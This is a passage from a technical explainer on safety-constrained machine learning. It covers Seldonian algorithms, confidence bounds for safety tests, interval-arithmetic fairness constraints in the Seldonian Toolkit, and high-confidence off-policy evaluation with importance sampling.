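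Candidate selection can make this worse because it favors solutions with a low predicted bound, and a policy whose harm is concentrated in rare disasters often has a lower predicted bound than one that spreads the same average harm evenly. If the user's limit were 0.0015, the policy with disasters would pass more than a third of the time, while a policy with harms spread evenly between 0 and 0.004 would almost never pass. Fresh safety data don't solve this problem, because the disasters will often be missing from them too.

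Several groups have measured how far approximate bounds fall short of their intended coverage. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated right-or-wrong test results for language models, drawing the true success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time on average. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short. Coverage is much worse when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, if the true rate of harmful records is 1%, a sample of 100 contains none 37% of the time. The interval then shrinks to a single point at zero and misses the true rate, so coverage cannot exceed 63%.

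Skewed scores cause similar trouble even when they are not just 0 or 1. Phan and colleagues found that Student's t exceeded its permitted error rate in small samples from a uniform distribution and from one with a long tail of high values. In their example of a strongly skewed log-normal distribution, the distribution of the sample average was still visibly skewed at 80 records, although a common rule of thumb treats 30 as enough for the normal approximation. Voráček and Orabona report a case in which t intervals were shorter than their own but had significantly less coverage than claimed.

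According to *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), the coverage error of the t method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so halving the error takes four times as many records. The error of bootstrap methods can shrink faster, at best in proportion to 1/n^(3/2). These rates are for large samples, and they don't help if the sample contains none of the events that matter.

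Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact binomial bound too wide and prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an improved normal approximation. This is sensible for comparing language models, where an error bar that is slightly too short matters little. In a safety test, excess width only causes more NSFs, while too little coverage breaks the guarantee. If 1,000 records are all harmless, the one-sided Wilson bound on the rate of harm is 0.0027. At a true rate just above that, 1,000 records would all be harmless 6.7% of the time, more than the permitted 5%.

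### The case for quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm whose safety test uses Student's t or the bootstrap is called quasi-Seldonian because its guarantee is only approximate. Thomas and colleagues built a Seldonian version of their regression algorithm using Hoeffding's inequality and a quasi-Seldonian version using Student's t.

They defend the approximate version mainly because it needs less data. Bounds that hold for every distribution tend to be looser than necessary, and for some problems every Seldonian algorithm might need an impractical amount of data. In the running example, Hoeffding's margin is 7.5 times that of Student's t, so Hoeffding's bound would need about 56 times as many records to match it. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also reported that the bootstrap greatly reduced the amount of data needed. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), it made the bounds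 about ten times as data-efficient on the heavily skewed data that arise when one evaluates a new policy using an old policy's records.

Thomas and colleagues add that scientists routinely rely on Student's t and the bootstrap, including in high-risk medical research. This argument is fair for averages of outcomes such as blood pressure, which vary moderately from patient to patient, but much weaker for rare side effects, where the approximation is least accurate. The comparison with medicine is also limited because candidate selection searches for solutions that will pass the safety test, whereas a medical trial usually tests a treatment chosen for other reasons.

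The argument that Student's t needs less data is also weaker now, because Hoeffding's inequality is no longer the obvious alternative. In the example, the exact binomial bound has a margin only a third larger than that of Student's t, so it would need less than twice as many records to match it. Even the simple betting bound would need only about four times as many records as Student's t. For yes-or-no harms in particular, there seems to be little reason to accept an approximation.

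Thomas and colleagues warn that a user may not know which false assumptions an algorithm relies on, and that a researcher could propose an algorithm whose assumptions are so far from the truth that using it would be irresponsible. They ask researchers to state the assumptions clearly and to make sure that the guarantee holds at least approximately for most problems.

They also warn against calling a method based on Student's t fully Seldonian on the condition that people use it only where the average is normally distributed. The theorem would then be true, but it would cover hardly any real use because real averages are only approximately normal. The condition would also shift responsibility for a false assumption to the user, who is usually least able to check it.

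*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* says in its abstract that its method is proven not to return an unsafe model more often than the user permits. But the main safety test uses Student's t, which guarantees this only if the average is normally distributed. The paper states this condition, and an appendix shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead.

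### Matching the bound to the data

The exact binomial bound is the natural choice for harms that either happen or don't, especially rare ones. A betting bound is usually the best valid option for scores with a known and reasonably narrow range, and recalculating the bets makes it tighter. The method of Phan and colleagues is a good alternative when there are a few dozen records. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful when simplicity matters more than saving data, such as in a proof or as a check on more complicated code.

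When estimates have a very wide possible range, the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds can be too loose to be useful. In a 2015 experiment, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 runs of one policy to find a lower bound on the average reward of another. The true average had to lie between 0 and 1. A single run's estimate could in principle exceed a billion, although the largest observed was about 316. The Hoeffding bound was about −5.8 million and the empirical Bernstein bound about −130,000. Anderson's bound was 0.055, because its lower bound replaces the highest estimates with the lowest possible value and never uses the upper limit. A truncated bound designed for such data, explained in a later section, reached 0.154.

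If scores have no upper limit, the bound needs some further assumption. Student's t is defensible with many records and moderate skew, as in the tutorial problem, provided the user knows that the result is quasi-Seldonian. The bootstrap can be used instead when the distribution of the average is noticeably skewed but the sample still contains plenty of the large values. Neither is suitable if most of the expected harm comes from events that the safety data may not contain.

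The user has to choose a bound before looking at the safety data, because the error probabilities add up if the user computes several bounds on those data and keeps the smallest. The candidate data can be used to compare bounds. If Student's t and a betting bound give similar answers there, the betting bound is valid without assuming normality and only slightly looser. If they differ widely, Student's t is tighter because it assumes normality, and the user should ask whether rare, large harms could make that assumption false.

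## How can a user build a constraint out of quantities that can be measured?

Every bound in the previous section applies to the average of one score per record. Some harms can be measured with one such average, such as the share of patients whose blood sugar drops too low. Others require several averages, such as the gap between two groups' error rates. In either case the user can name the harm but doesn't know g(θ) for any model. Thomas and colleagues therefore make the designer responsible for providing an *interface*, a way for users to specify g without knowing any of its values.

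### Three ways to specify a harm

According to UMass, the simplest interface to implement is the one in the tutorial algorithm, where the user supplies a function that gives an unbiased estimate of g (one that is right on average) for each record. In the regression algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, this function pairs a person from group A with one from group B and subtracts one prediction error from the other. To equalize the average predictions instead, a user can subtract the predictions and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

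Some quantities, most often ratios, have no unbiased estimate. Suppose a true rate is 0.5, and its estimate from the data is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. These estimates average 0.5, but their reciprocals, 2.5 and 1.67, average 2.08 instead of 2. Thomas and colleagues encountered this problem with disparate impact, a fairness measure that divides one group's rate of positive predictions by another's.

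A second interface asks the user to label outcomes as harmful (1) or not (0). A doctor can mark the days on which a patient had hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, without knowing which insulin policies cause it. UMass' *Advanced Topics* explains how the labels become a constraint. For each record, the estimate of g is the label under the new model minus the label under the current one, so that

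g(θ) = Pr(harm | θ) − Pr(harm | current model)

and g(θ) ≤ 0 means that the new model does not make the harm more frequent. If the user subtracts a fixed number p instead, the constraint limits the probability of harm to p.

The amount of labeling depends on the problem. In a treatment problem, the user labels only what happened to the patients (the next section explains how to estimate what would happen under a different policy). For a classifier, the user may have to label every possible prediction for every record. A regression model can make infinitely many predictions, so the user has to write a rule that assigns the labels.

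UMass credits a third interface to Stephen Giguere, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. The designer programs unbiased estimates for a list of common quantities, called *base variables*, such as the mean squared error or one group's false-positive rate. The user then types a formula that combines them. Only the base variables need unbiased estimates, so the formula can contain ratios.

### From a formula to a bound

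Suppose a user wants the false-positive rates of two groups to differ by at most 0.10. A false positive is a positive prediction for someone whose true outcome is negative. If A and B are the two rates, the user types g = |A − B| − 0.10, and the program turns the formula into a tree:

```
            minus
           /     \
   absolute       0.10
     value
       |
     minus
    /     \
   A       B
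```

The leaves of the tree are base variables and constants, and every other node applies an operation to the nodes directly below it. The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each base variable from the safety data, then moves up the tree. At each operation, it finds the smallest and largest results that the intervals below allow. The upper end of the interval at the top node, or root, is the bound U that the safety test compares with 0.

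Chance errors can arise only in the leaves' intervals. If each of these contains its true value, interval arithmetic guarantees that the root's interval contains g(θ). The algorithm therefore divides δ among the leaves so that, by the union bound, the probability that any leaf's interval misses its true value is at most δ.

*Constructing Constraint Objectives for Common Fairness Definitions*, part of the supplement to a paper on a Seldonian algorithm called RobinHood, proves rules for the individual operations. Let x lie in [a, b] and y in [c, d]:

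| Operation | Resulting interval |
|---|---|
| x + y | [a + c, b + d] |
| x − y | [a − d, b − c] |
| x × y | From the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd |
| 1/y, if [c, d] does not contain 0 | [1/d, 1/c] |
| x / y | Apply the rule for 1/y, then the rule for products |
| Absolute value of x, if [a, b] contains 0 | From 0 to the larger of the absolute values of a and b |
| Absolute value of x, otherwise | From the smaller to the larger of the absolute values of a and b |
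| Maximum of x and y | [max(a, c), max(b, d)] |

A confidence interval can miss the true value at either end, so each leaf's share of δ has to be split between the two ends. RobinHood's pseudocode instead uses the whole share at each end, so the union bound only limits the total failure probability to 2δ. Halving the shares before using the code restores the limit of δ.

The rule for 1/y doesn't work if [c, d] contains 0, because 1/y can be arbitrarily large, positive or negative, when y is near 0. The interval can easily contain 0 when an event is rare. For example, with 1,000 people and an observed rate of 3%, a Hoeffding interval can run from −0.017 to 0.077. RobinHood then returns an undefined value. The developers' later software replaces an undefined upper bound with infinity, so the test fails.

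A user can often avoid division when constraining a ratio. For positive rates A and B, A/B ≥ 0.8 is equivalent to 0.8B − A ≤ 0, and 0.8B − A has an unbiased estimate. A limit on disparate impact in both directions becomes two constraints of this kind.

### A worked example

Suppose the safety data show false-positive rates of 0.20 in group A and 0.23 in group B, and δ is 0.05. The absolute value requires both ends of both intervals, so the algorithm computes four one-sided Hoeffding bounds, each with an error probability of 0.0125. With n people per group, the margin is

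√(ln(1/0.0125) / (2n))

| Quantity | 1,000 people per group | 4,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| A | [0.153, 0.247] | [0.177, 0.223] |
| B | [0.183, 0.277] | [0.207, 0.253] |
| A − B | [−0.124, 0.064] | [−0.077, 0.017] |
| Absolute value of A − B | [0, 0.124] | [0, 0.077] |
| g | [−0.100, 0.024] | [−0.100, −0.023] |
| Result | No Solution Found | Model returned |

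The observed gap in false positive rates is 0.03 at both sample sizes, within the limit of 0.10. With 1,000 people per group, the upper confidence bound on the gap is 0.124, so the test fails. With 4,000, the bound falls to 0.077 and the test passes. These sample sizes include only people whose true outcome is negative, since nobody else can be a false positive. If half the people in each group have a negative outcome, the larger sample requires 8,000 safety records per group.

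### Why these bounds are loose

Interval arithmetic calculates the upper bound on the gap by placing A at the bottom of its interval and B at the top of its own. This adds the two margins in full, even though the two rates come from different people, so such large errors in opposite directions rarely occur together.

The remedy is to bound the difference directly. Thomas and colleagues pair people from the two groups and take the difference within each pair, which gives a single list of differences. They then need only two bounds, each with an error probability of δ/2. With Hoeffding's inequality this helps only a little, because the difference between two yes-or-no scores ranges from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score. Pairing also discards the leftover records in the larger group.

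Hoeffding's inequality has a more general form that applies to the difference between two independent averages without any pairing. For n people per group and an error probability of δ/2 in each direction, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/n). If the observed rates stay at 0.20 and 0.23, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bound on the gap with 1,000 people per group | People per group needed to pass |
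|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for A and B | 0.124 | 1,789 |
| Paired differences | 0.116 | 1,506 |
| Difference between the averages | 0.091 | 753 |

The direct bound would therefore have passed the model that failed in the worked example. But someone has to derive that bound for the particular formula, whereas interval arithmetic works for any formula a user types.

Intervals also become too wide when a variable appears more than once, because the rules treat each appearance as a separate unknown. Suppose A and B both lie in [0.2, 0.3] and the formula contains A/(A + B). Interval arithmetic gives [0.33, 0.75]. The lower end uses 0.2 for A in the numerator and 0.3 in the denominator, which is impossible because A has only one value. Rewriting the fraction as 1/(1 + B/A), where each variable appears once, gives the exact interval, [0.4, 0.6].

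The number of records each bound needs grows slowly as δ is divided more ways, because the error probability affects Hoeffding's margin only through its logarithm. Ten leaves with two-sided intervals need 20 bounds. At δ = 5%, each needs about twice as many records as a single bound that uses all of δ to achieve the same margin. The program can also skip bounds that don't affect the result. For a limit on A alone, it needs only A's upper bound.

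The user can also divide δ unevenly, giving more of it to the leaves with the least data. Suppose group A has 10,000 people and group B has 500. With four equal shares, the margins for the two rates add up to 0.081. Giving nine tenths of δ to group B reduces the total only to 0.079. Rewriting the formula or bounding a difference directly will usually reduce the total more. As with the choice of bound, the user has to fix the division before looking at the safety data.

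### The Seldonian Toolkit

*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents software that implements the typed interface. The toolkit's Engine library runs the algorithm, and its Experiments library measures how the algorithm performs with different amounts of data. Users can build constraints by dragging blocks in a browser program. Hoag and colleagues want experts such as doctors and hiring managers to define the constraints, while software engineers handle the rest.

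A typical constraint is `abs((PR | [M]) - (PR | [F])) <= 0.15`. PR is the positive rate, the share of people for whom the model makes a positive prediction, and the brackets restrict it to men or to women. Users can combine attributes, so `(FPR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2` limits the false-positive rate for women in one racial group. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview*, a formula can contain the four arithmetic operations, minimum, maximum, absolute value, the exponential function, constants and built-in statistics. Each formula can have at most one inequality sign, so the tutorial problem from earlier, which requires an error between 1.25 and 2.0, needs two formulas, each with its own δ.

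The software rewrites each formula as g ≤ 0 and builds the tree. It divides δ equally among the distinct base variables unless the user sets other shares, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's documentation for *seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*. A variable that appears twice gets only one share, although the interval arithmetic treats its appearances as unrelated.

After a run, the user can look up the value of U for each constraint, as the Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* demonstrates. This helps identify which constraint blocked a model, but a user who adjusts the model in response needs new safety data.

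A user can easily change a definition by editing the typed formula. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial D* compares the toolkit with Fairlearn, a fairness library whose built-in constraints compare one group with the average over all groups. To match that definition, the tutorial replaces the women's positive rate in the formula with the overall positive rate and changes nothing else.

The software rejects formulas it cannot parse, but it cannot tell whether a valid formula expresses what the user meant. The RobinHood supplement contains an example of such a mistake. Equalized odds, a common definition of fairness, requires two groups to have the same false-positive rate and the same true-positive rate. The supplement's formula instead compares each group's false-positive rate with the *other* group's *true*-positive rate. Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a true-positive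 rate of 0.9 for women, and the reverse for men. It violates equalized odds badly, yet the printed formula scores it as perfectly fair. With enough data, an algorithm that used this formula could return the classifier without breaking its guarantee. (Tutorial D has a correct version.)

### Constraints that users cannot write this way

Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some safety constraints are hard to express mathematically, and give the example of a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger. A user without technical training could hardly write a formula that prohibits this, but could recognize the injury and label it. UMass lists interfaces based on natural language or demonstrations as an open problem.

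The built-in statistics are all averages. If a user cares more about the worst 5% of outcomes than about the average one, a developer has to program a new kind of leaf with its own confidence bound. A user can write a requirement that a harm *never* occur as a rate of at most 0, but no valid upper bound on an unknown rate can reach 0 with finite data, so the user has to tolerate some positive rate.

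Other formulas refer to outcomes that nobody recorded. The RobinHood supplement describes a bank that wants equal false-negative rates for men and women, where a false negative is an applicant who would have repaid a loan but didn't get one. The supplement assumes that the bank has unbiased estimates of its error rates, but a bank normally doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank can write the formula, but it needs another source of data, or further assumptions about the rejected applicants, to compute an interval for that leaf.

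## How can a new policy be judged without running it?

A hospital's records show how patients fared on the insulin doses they received, but not how they would have fared on other doses. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate the average outcome of a policy that nobody has run. High-confidence off-policy evaluation adds the confidence bound required for a safety test.

The *behavior policy*, πb, produced the records, and the *evaluation policy*, πe, is the new one. In state s, a policy π chooses action a with probability π(a|s). The state is the information available at the time, such as a patient's blood sugar. A *trajectory* H is one full sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as a patient's day or a customer's visits to a website. Its *return* R(H) is the sum of its rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The aim is to bound J(πe), the expected return under the new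 policy. For the bounds in earlier sections, a whole trajectory counts as one record, however many decisions it contains.

### Reweighting the old records

Suppose a clinic has chosen at random between two drugs, giving drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%. A new policy would reverse these shares. Of 100 past patients, 80 took A and 40 of them recovered, while 20 took B and 15 recovered. Patients on B are four times as common under the new policy, so each gets a weight of 4. Patients on A are a quarter as common and get a weight of 0.25. The estimated recovery rate under the new policy is

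(40 × 0.25 + 15 × 4) / 100 = 70%

compared with 55% under the old one. This method is *importance sampling*, and the weights are importance weights.

With several decisions in a row, the weight is the probability of the whole trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factors. Some describe the environment, such as how blood sugar responds to a dose, and the others are the policy's action probabilities. The environment's factors are unknown, but they are the same under both policies and cancel. For a trajectory of T steps, this leaves

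w(H) = [πe(a₁|s₁) / πb(a₁|s₁)] × … × [πe(a_T|s_T) / πb(a_T|s_T)]

The importance-sampling estimate from one trajectory is X = w(H) × R(H). It is unbiased because, averaged over the trajectories that the old policy produces,

E[X] = Σ Pr(H|πb) × [Pr(H|πe) / Pr(H|πb)] × R(H) = Σ Pr(H|πe) × R(H) = J(πe)

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. The proof needs no model of the environment, but it does need the behavior policy's action probabilities. Software can log these, whereas a doctor's notes rarely say how likely the doctor was to choose another dose.

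The proof also needs the *support condition*, which requires the old policy to have some chance of taking any action the new one might take in the same state. If the clinic had never prescribed drug B, its records would contain no data on B, and the sum would leave out every trajectory in which the new policy prescribes it. Because returns are never negative, the estimate would be too low on average. Thomas and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the return would still be valid, although it may be far below the true value. More records from the same policy would not supply the missing data, a point that *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes about audits that rely on an agent's operating logs.

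### Why the estimates are hard to bound

The weights average 1 if the support condition holds, but a single weight can be very large. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million.

In an extreme case, the old policy chooses between two actions by coin toss, and the new policy always takes the first. A trajectory then has a weight of 2²⁰ if the old policy took the first action all 20 times, and 0 otherwise. Averaging the weighted returns gives an estimate that is correct on average over all data sets but useless in nearly every one. In 91% of data sets with 100,000 trajectories, no trajectory matches the new policy, so the estimate is 0 however good that policy is. In the remaining 9%, the estimate is usually about ten times the matching trajectory's return, so it can be far above the highest possible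 return of 1.

Real policies usually differ less sharply, but most of their estimates are still near 0 and a few are very large. This loosens the bounds described earlier, because Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both add a margin that grows with the largest *possible* estimate, even if no actual estimate comes close to it.

### Cutting off the tail

Thomas and colleagues solved this problem with a truncated bound. They choose a level c and replace every estimate above c with c itself, so that Y = min(X, c). They then apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the cut values, which lie between 0 and c. For n trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ,

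J(πe) ≥ Ȳ − S√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ is the average of the cut values and S is their standard deviation. The largest possible weight no longer appears in the formula.

Cutting large values down to smaller ones can only lower the expected value. This bias is harmless because any number below the expected value of Y is also below the expected value of X. The full theorem allows a different c for each trajectory and doesn't require the estimates to be identically distributed, so the records can come from several old policies.

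The choice of c is a compromise, because a high c makes the last term large and a low c lowers the average too much. The theorem requires c to be fixed without looking at the trajectories that go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside one twentieth of the data to choose it. For each possible c, they use the average and standard deviation of this part to predict the bound on the rest, and they pick the c with the highest prediction. A Seldonian algorithm could choose c using the candidate data instead, which would leave all the safety data for the bound. Thomas contrasts this approach with a method that Bottou and colleagues published in 2013, which discards weights above a cutoff taken from the same data and so has only an approximate guarantee.

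The test that produced the extreme bounds quoted earlier used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Each trajectory had 20 steps, so a ratio of about 3 at every step was enough to make the largest possible estimate exceed a billion. The 100,000 estimates averaged 0.191.

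| Bound | 95% lower bound on J(πe) | Effect of the largest possible estimate, b |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | 0.154 | None |
| Anderson | 0.055 | None |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | Margin grows with b/n |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | Margin grows with b/√n |

Returns cannot be negative, so the last two bounds contain no information. The best cutoff was about 100. At that cutoff, the term containing c lowers the bound by less than 0.01.

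### Turning the bound around for harms

A constraint on harm needs an *upper* bound, which cutting the largest values doesn't directly provide. If X estimates expected harm, cutting lowers the average and could hide the trajectories that make a policy dangerous. Subtracting each estimate from the largest possible value doesn't help either, because that value may be in the billions and the long tail moves to the low end, where cutting the largest values doesn't shorten it.

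Thomas solves this by reversing the score before weighting it. If h(H) is the harm in a trajectory H, on a scale from 0 to 1, the user weights 1 − h(H) instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truncated bound then gives a number L below the expected value of 1 − h(H), so the expected harm is at most 1 − L. If the limit on expected harm is τ, the safety test computes U = 1 − L − τ and passes the policy if U ≤ 0.

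This version also safely handles actions the old policy could never take. Trajectories that the old policy could never produce add nothing to the average of the reversed scores, which has the same effect as assigning them maximum harm, whereas weighting h directly would treat them as harmless.

Cutting the weights and subtracting the margins make it hard to certify that a harm is rare. For a policy that never causes harm, every reversed score is 1, so the estimates equal the weights, which average 1. In the mountain-car test, cutting and the margins together took about a fifth off the average. A similar loss here would give L = 0.8, and the user could conclude only that the harm is at most 20%. To certify a limit of 1%, the user must show that the weights average at least 0.99 after cutting, which requires either a lot of data or a new policy very close to the old one.

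### The digital-marketing tests

Thomas and colleagues, working with Adobe, also tried the bound on online advertising. They trained a simulator on data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The policy used 31 numbers describing a user to choose between two classes of advertisements, up to 20 times per user. Each click gave a reward of 1. Users clicked on well under 1% of the advertisements, so most trajectories contained no reward.

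The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the 95% lower bound for the new one was 0.077, just above the old policy's performance, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues then ran the new policy for another million trajectories, which raised the bound to about 0.081. (The paper prints 0.81, evidently a misprint.) Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

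Each of these bounds holds with 95% confidence on its own. If a company checks several of them and switches policies when any one beats the old performance, it has to add up the error probabilities, as with repeated safety tests.

Thomas's dissertation has a second marketing test that needed much less data. It used another company's records, with at most ten decisions per user and 100,000 trajectories, a tenth of them from a policy that chose advertisements at random. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, compared with 0.432% for the main old policy. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%. The shorter trajectories probably explain much of why less data was needed. Thomas also used a refinement called *per-decision* importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. A click on the third visit cannot depend on advertisements shown later,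 so the later ratios would only add noise. According to the dissertation, researchers at Adobe were then using such bounds to evaluate new policies.

The bounds were also very conservative. In Thomas's simulations, the exact methods almost never made an error, although the guarantee permitted errors 5% of the time. Researchers have since tried to tighten the bounds, usually by giving up part of the guarantee or making further assumptions.

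### Estimates with less noise

A simple way to tame the weights is to divide by their sum instead of by the number of trajectories:

Σ w(H) R(H) / Σ w(H)

This *self-normalized* (or weighted) estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and it usually varies much less than the unnormalized estimate. But it is biased toward the old policy's performance. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the return the old policy obtained. The bias shrinks as more data are collected.

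Thomas combined a version of this estimate with the bootstrap and got the tightest bounds in his tests. But when the new policy was worse than the old one and data were scarce, the bounds exceeded the new policy's true performance far more often than the permitted 5% of the time. He argues that this matters little when the aim is to beat the old policy, because an estimate biased toward the old policy's performance won't make a worse policy look better than the old one. This argument doesn't apply to a fixed limit on harm. If the old policy harms 3% of patients, the new one harms 10%, and the limit is 5%, an estimate that starts near 3% could let the new policy through.

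*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower bound for the self-normalized estimate that holds at every sample size and needs no cutoff. The bound subtracts a margin for noise and multiplies the result by a factor that corrects for the bias. In a simulated problem with 5,000 records, the policy with the highest lower bound was the best of the three in every trial. Choosing policies by a rival bound based on smoothed weights gave an average reward of 0.71, compared with 1.00 for the best policy.

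The result covers only problems with a single decision, and it assumes that exactly one action in each situation is right and earns a reward of 1. This assumption suits a classifier that receives feedback only on whether its prediction was correct, but not a treatment problem in which several doses may be safe.

*Doubly robust* estimation uses a model of the environment to reduce the noise. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended it from single decisions to sequences. For one decision with reward r, the estimate is

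V̂(s) + w × (r − R̂(s, a))

where R̂(s, a) is the model's prediction of the reward and V̂(s) is the average prediction over the actions the new policy might take. The weight now multiplies only the model's error. If the reward is 1, the prediction is 0.9 and the weight is 20, the weighted term is 2 instead of 20. For a sequence, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at each step, working backward from the end.

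A wrong model doesn't bias the doubly robust estimate, because the model's errors in the estimate's two parts cancel on average. This requires known action probabilities and a model fitted to separate data. In Jiang and Li's own mountain-car tests, with up to 100 steps, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller error than either form of importance sampling when they split the data well between fitting the model and computing the estimate.

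A better estimate doesn't always give a better exact bound. A large weight on a negative error can push a doubly robust estimate far below 0, so the truncated bound, which requires nonnegative estimates, doesn't apply. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but its margin again depends on the largest possible weight. Jiang and Li say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and use a normal approximation instead. An algorithm that uses this approximation in its safety test is only quasi-Seldonian.

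They also proved a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate when nothing is known about how the environment works, so that the whole history may matter at every step. The bound contains the squares of the multiplied ratios, so it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The doubly robust estimate reaches this bound if its model is perfect. A lower variance requires either some bias or an assumption about the environment.

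Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept some bias to reduce error. They normalize the weights in the doubly robust estimate and blend the result with a purely model-based prediction. In their simulations, this often reduced the mean squared error by orders of magnitude. A low mean squared error is useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't bound the probability of approving a bad one.

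### Bounds that rely on a model

Importance sampling requires knowing the old policy's action probabilities. *Bootstrapping with Models* describes an alternative for when they are unknown. The method resamples the trajectories, fits a model of the environment to each resample, and simulates the new policy in each model. After 2,000 rounds, the 5th percentile of the simulated returns serves as an approximate 95% lower bound.

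This method needed much less data than importance sampling in two simulated tasks, but the model can be wrong in a way that more data won't fix. In one task, where a point has to move around cliffs to reach a goal, the researchers fitted a type of model that could not represent the true motion, and the bound settled at the wrong value. It happened to be too low, which is safe, but an error in the other direction would make it too high at any sample size. The paper derives a limit on this error, but the limit is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice. The paper recommends exact methods when safety requires a strict guarantee and there are enough data.

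Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, also avoid importance weights and instead use the value function, which gives the expected return after each action in each state. This function must satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Their method finds all value functions in a chosen class that fit the equation closely enough on the recorded data. The lowest and highest returns these functions give are the confidence bounds.

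These bounds hold for finite data and don't require the old policy's probabilities. But the proof assumes that the true value function belongs to the chosen class. A smaller class gives tighter bounds but is more likely to leave out the true function. Users can't check this assumption with certainty from the data, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the normality assumption in a t-test.

### Bounding more than the average

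All the bounds so far concern an expected value, but a user may also want to limit how much outcomes vary. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) estimates the whole distribution of returns under the new policy. To estimate the probability of a return of at most x, the method adds up the weights of the trajectories whose return is at most x and divides by the total number of trajectories.

The method then puts a confidence band around the whole curve. To bound the variance, for example, it looks for the largest variance that any curve inside the band could have. The same band gives bounds on the average, any percentile and the average of the worst outcomes. All these bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ, so the user doesn't have to divide δ among them. They can be used to build constraints that the Seldonian Toolkit's built-in averages cannot express. The large weights are still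 a problem because the band depends on them too.

### Long sequences of decisions

Researchers call the exponential growth of the noise the *curse of horizon*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates that, in one example, the variance of the weights is 2.8 after 4 steps, 256 after 16 and 5.8 billion after 64. When the survey estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated trajectories instead, the estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the trajectories responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear. A user who estimates the noise from a sample can therefore be falsely reassured, as can one who relies on Student's t when disasters are rare.

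*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports that the numbers often grew too large for the computer to store, and advises great skepticism about any conclusion drawn once that happens.

Even similar policies have this problem if the sequence is long enough. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested simulated robots over 1,000 steps, using data in which 90% of the actions came from the evaluation policy and 10% were random. Importance sampling estimates still either vanished or varied wildly. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, this happens because the chance of 1,000 steps without a random action is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁵.

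The main remedy is *marginalized* importance sampling. It compares how often each policy reaches a given state at a given step, using a single ratio of those frequencies instead of a product of ratios along the trajectory. This helps because two policies may visit much the same states even if they almost never produce the same 1,000 actions. It can remove the exponential growth, but only if the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A patient's current blood sugar doesn't meet that condition if yesterday's insulin is still active. The frequencies are also unknown and have to be estimated, so the method loses the exact guarantee of the truncated bound unless the user can also bound the estimation error.

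Other recent interval methods make similar trade-offs. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) predicts a range for a single future return from short trajectory segments. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and weakens if the estimated weights are inaccurate. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates new trajectories from a fitted model and applies to problems with a finite set of states and actions. *PERRY* (2025) adds synthetic data to the real records.

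Another option is to collect better data. *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses old records to design a policy that collects data for evaluating another, the target policy. For a single decision, the best such policy takes each action in proportion to its probability under the target policy times the size of its expected outcome. The importance-sampling estimate stays unbiased and varies less than an estimate from running the target policy itself. If the outcome is a harm, though, this policy takes the more harmful actions more often, which is fine in a simulator but not with patients.

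## How can a policy be improved without making it more harmful?

The bounds in the previous section are for testing a policy that somebody has already proposed. To improve a policy, an algorithm must also search for a promising candidate without invalidating the test. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues combined the search and the test. The user sets δ and a minimum expected return, such as the estimated return of the current policy. The probability that the algorithm outputs a policy below this minimum is at most δ.

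### One improvement or many

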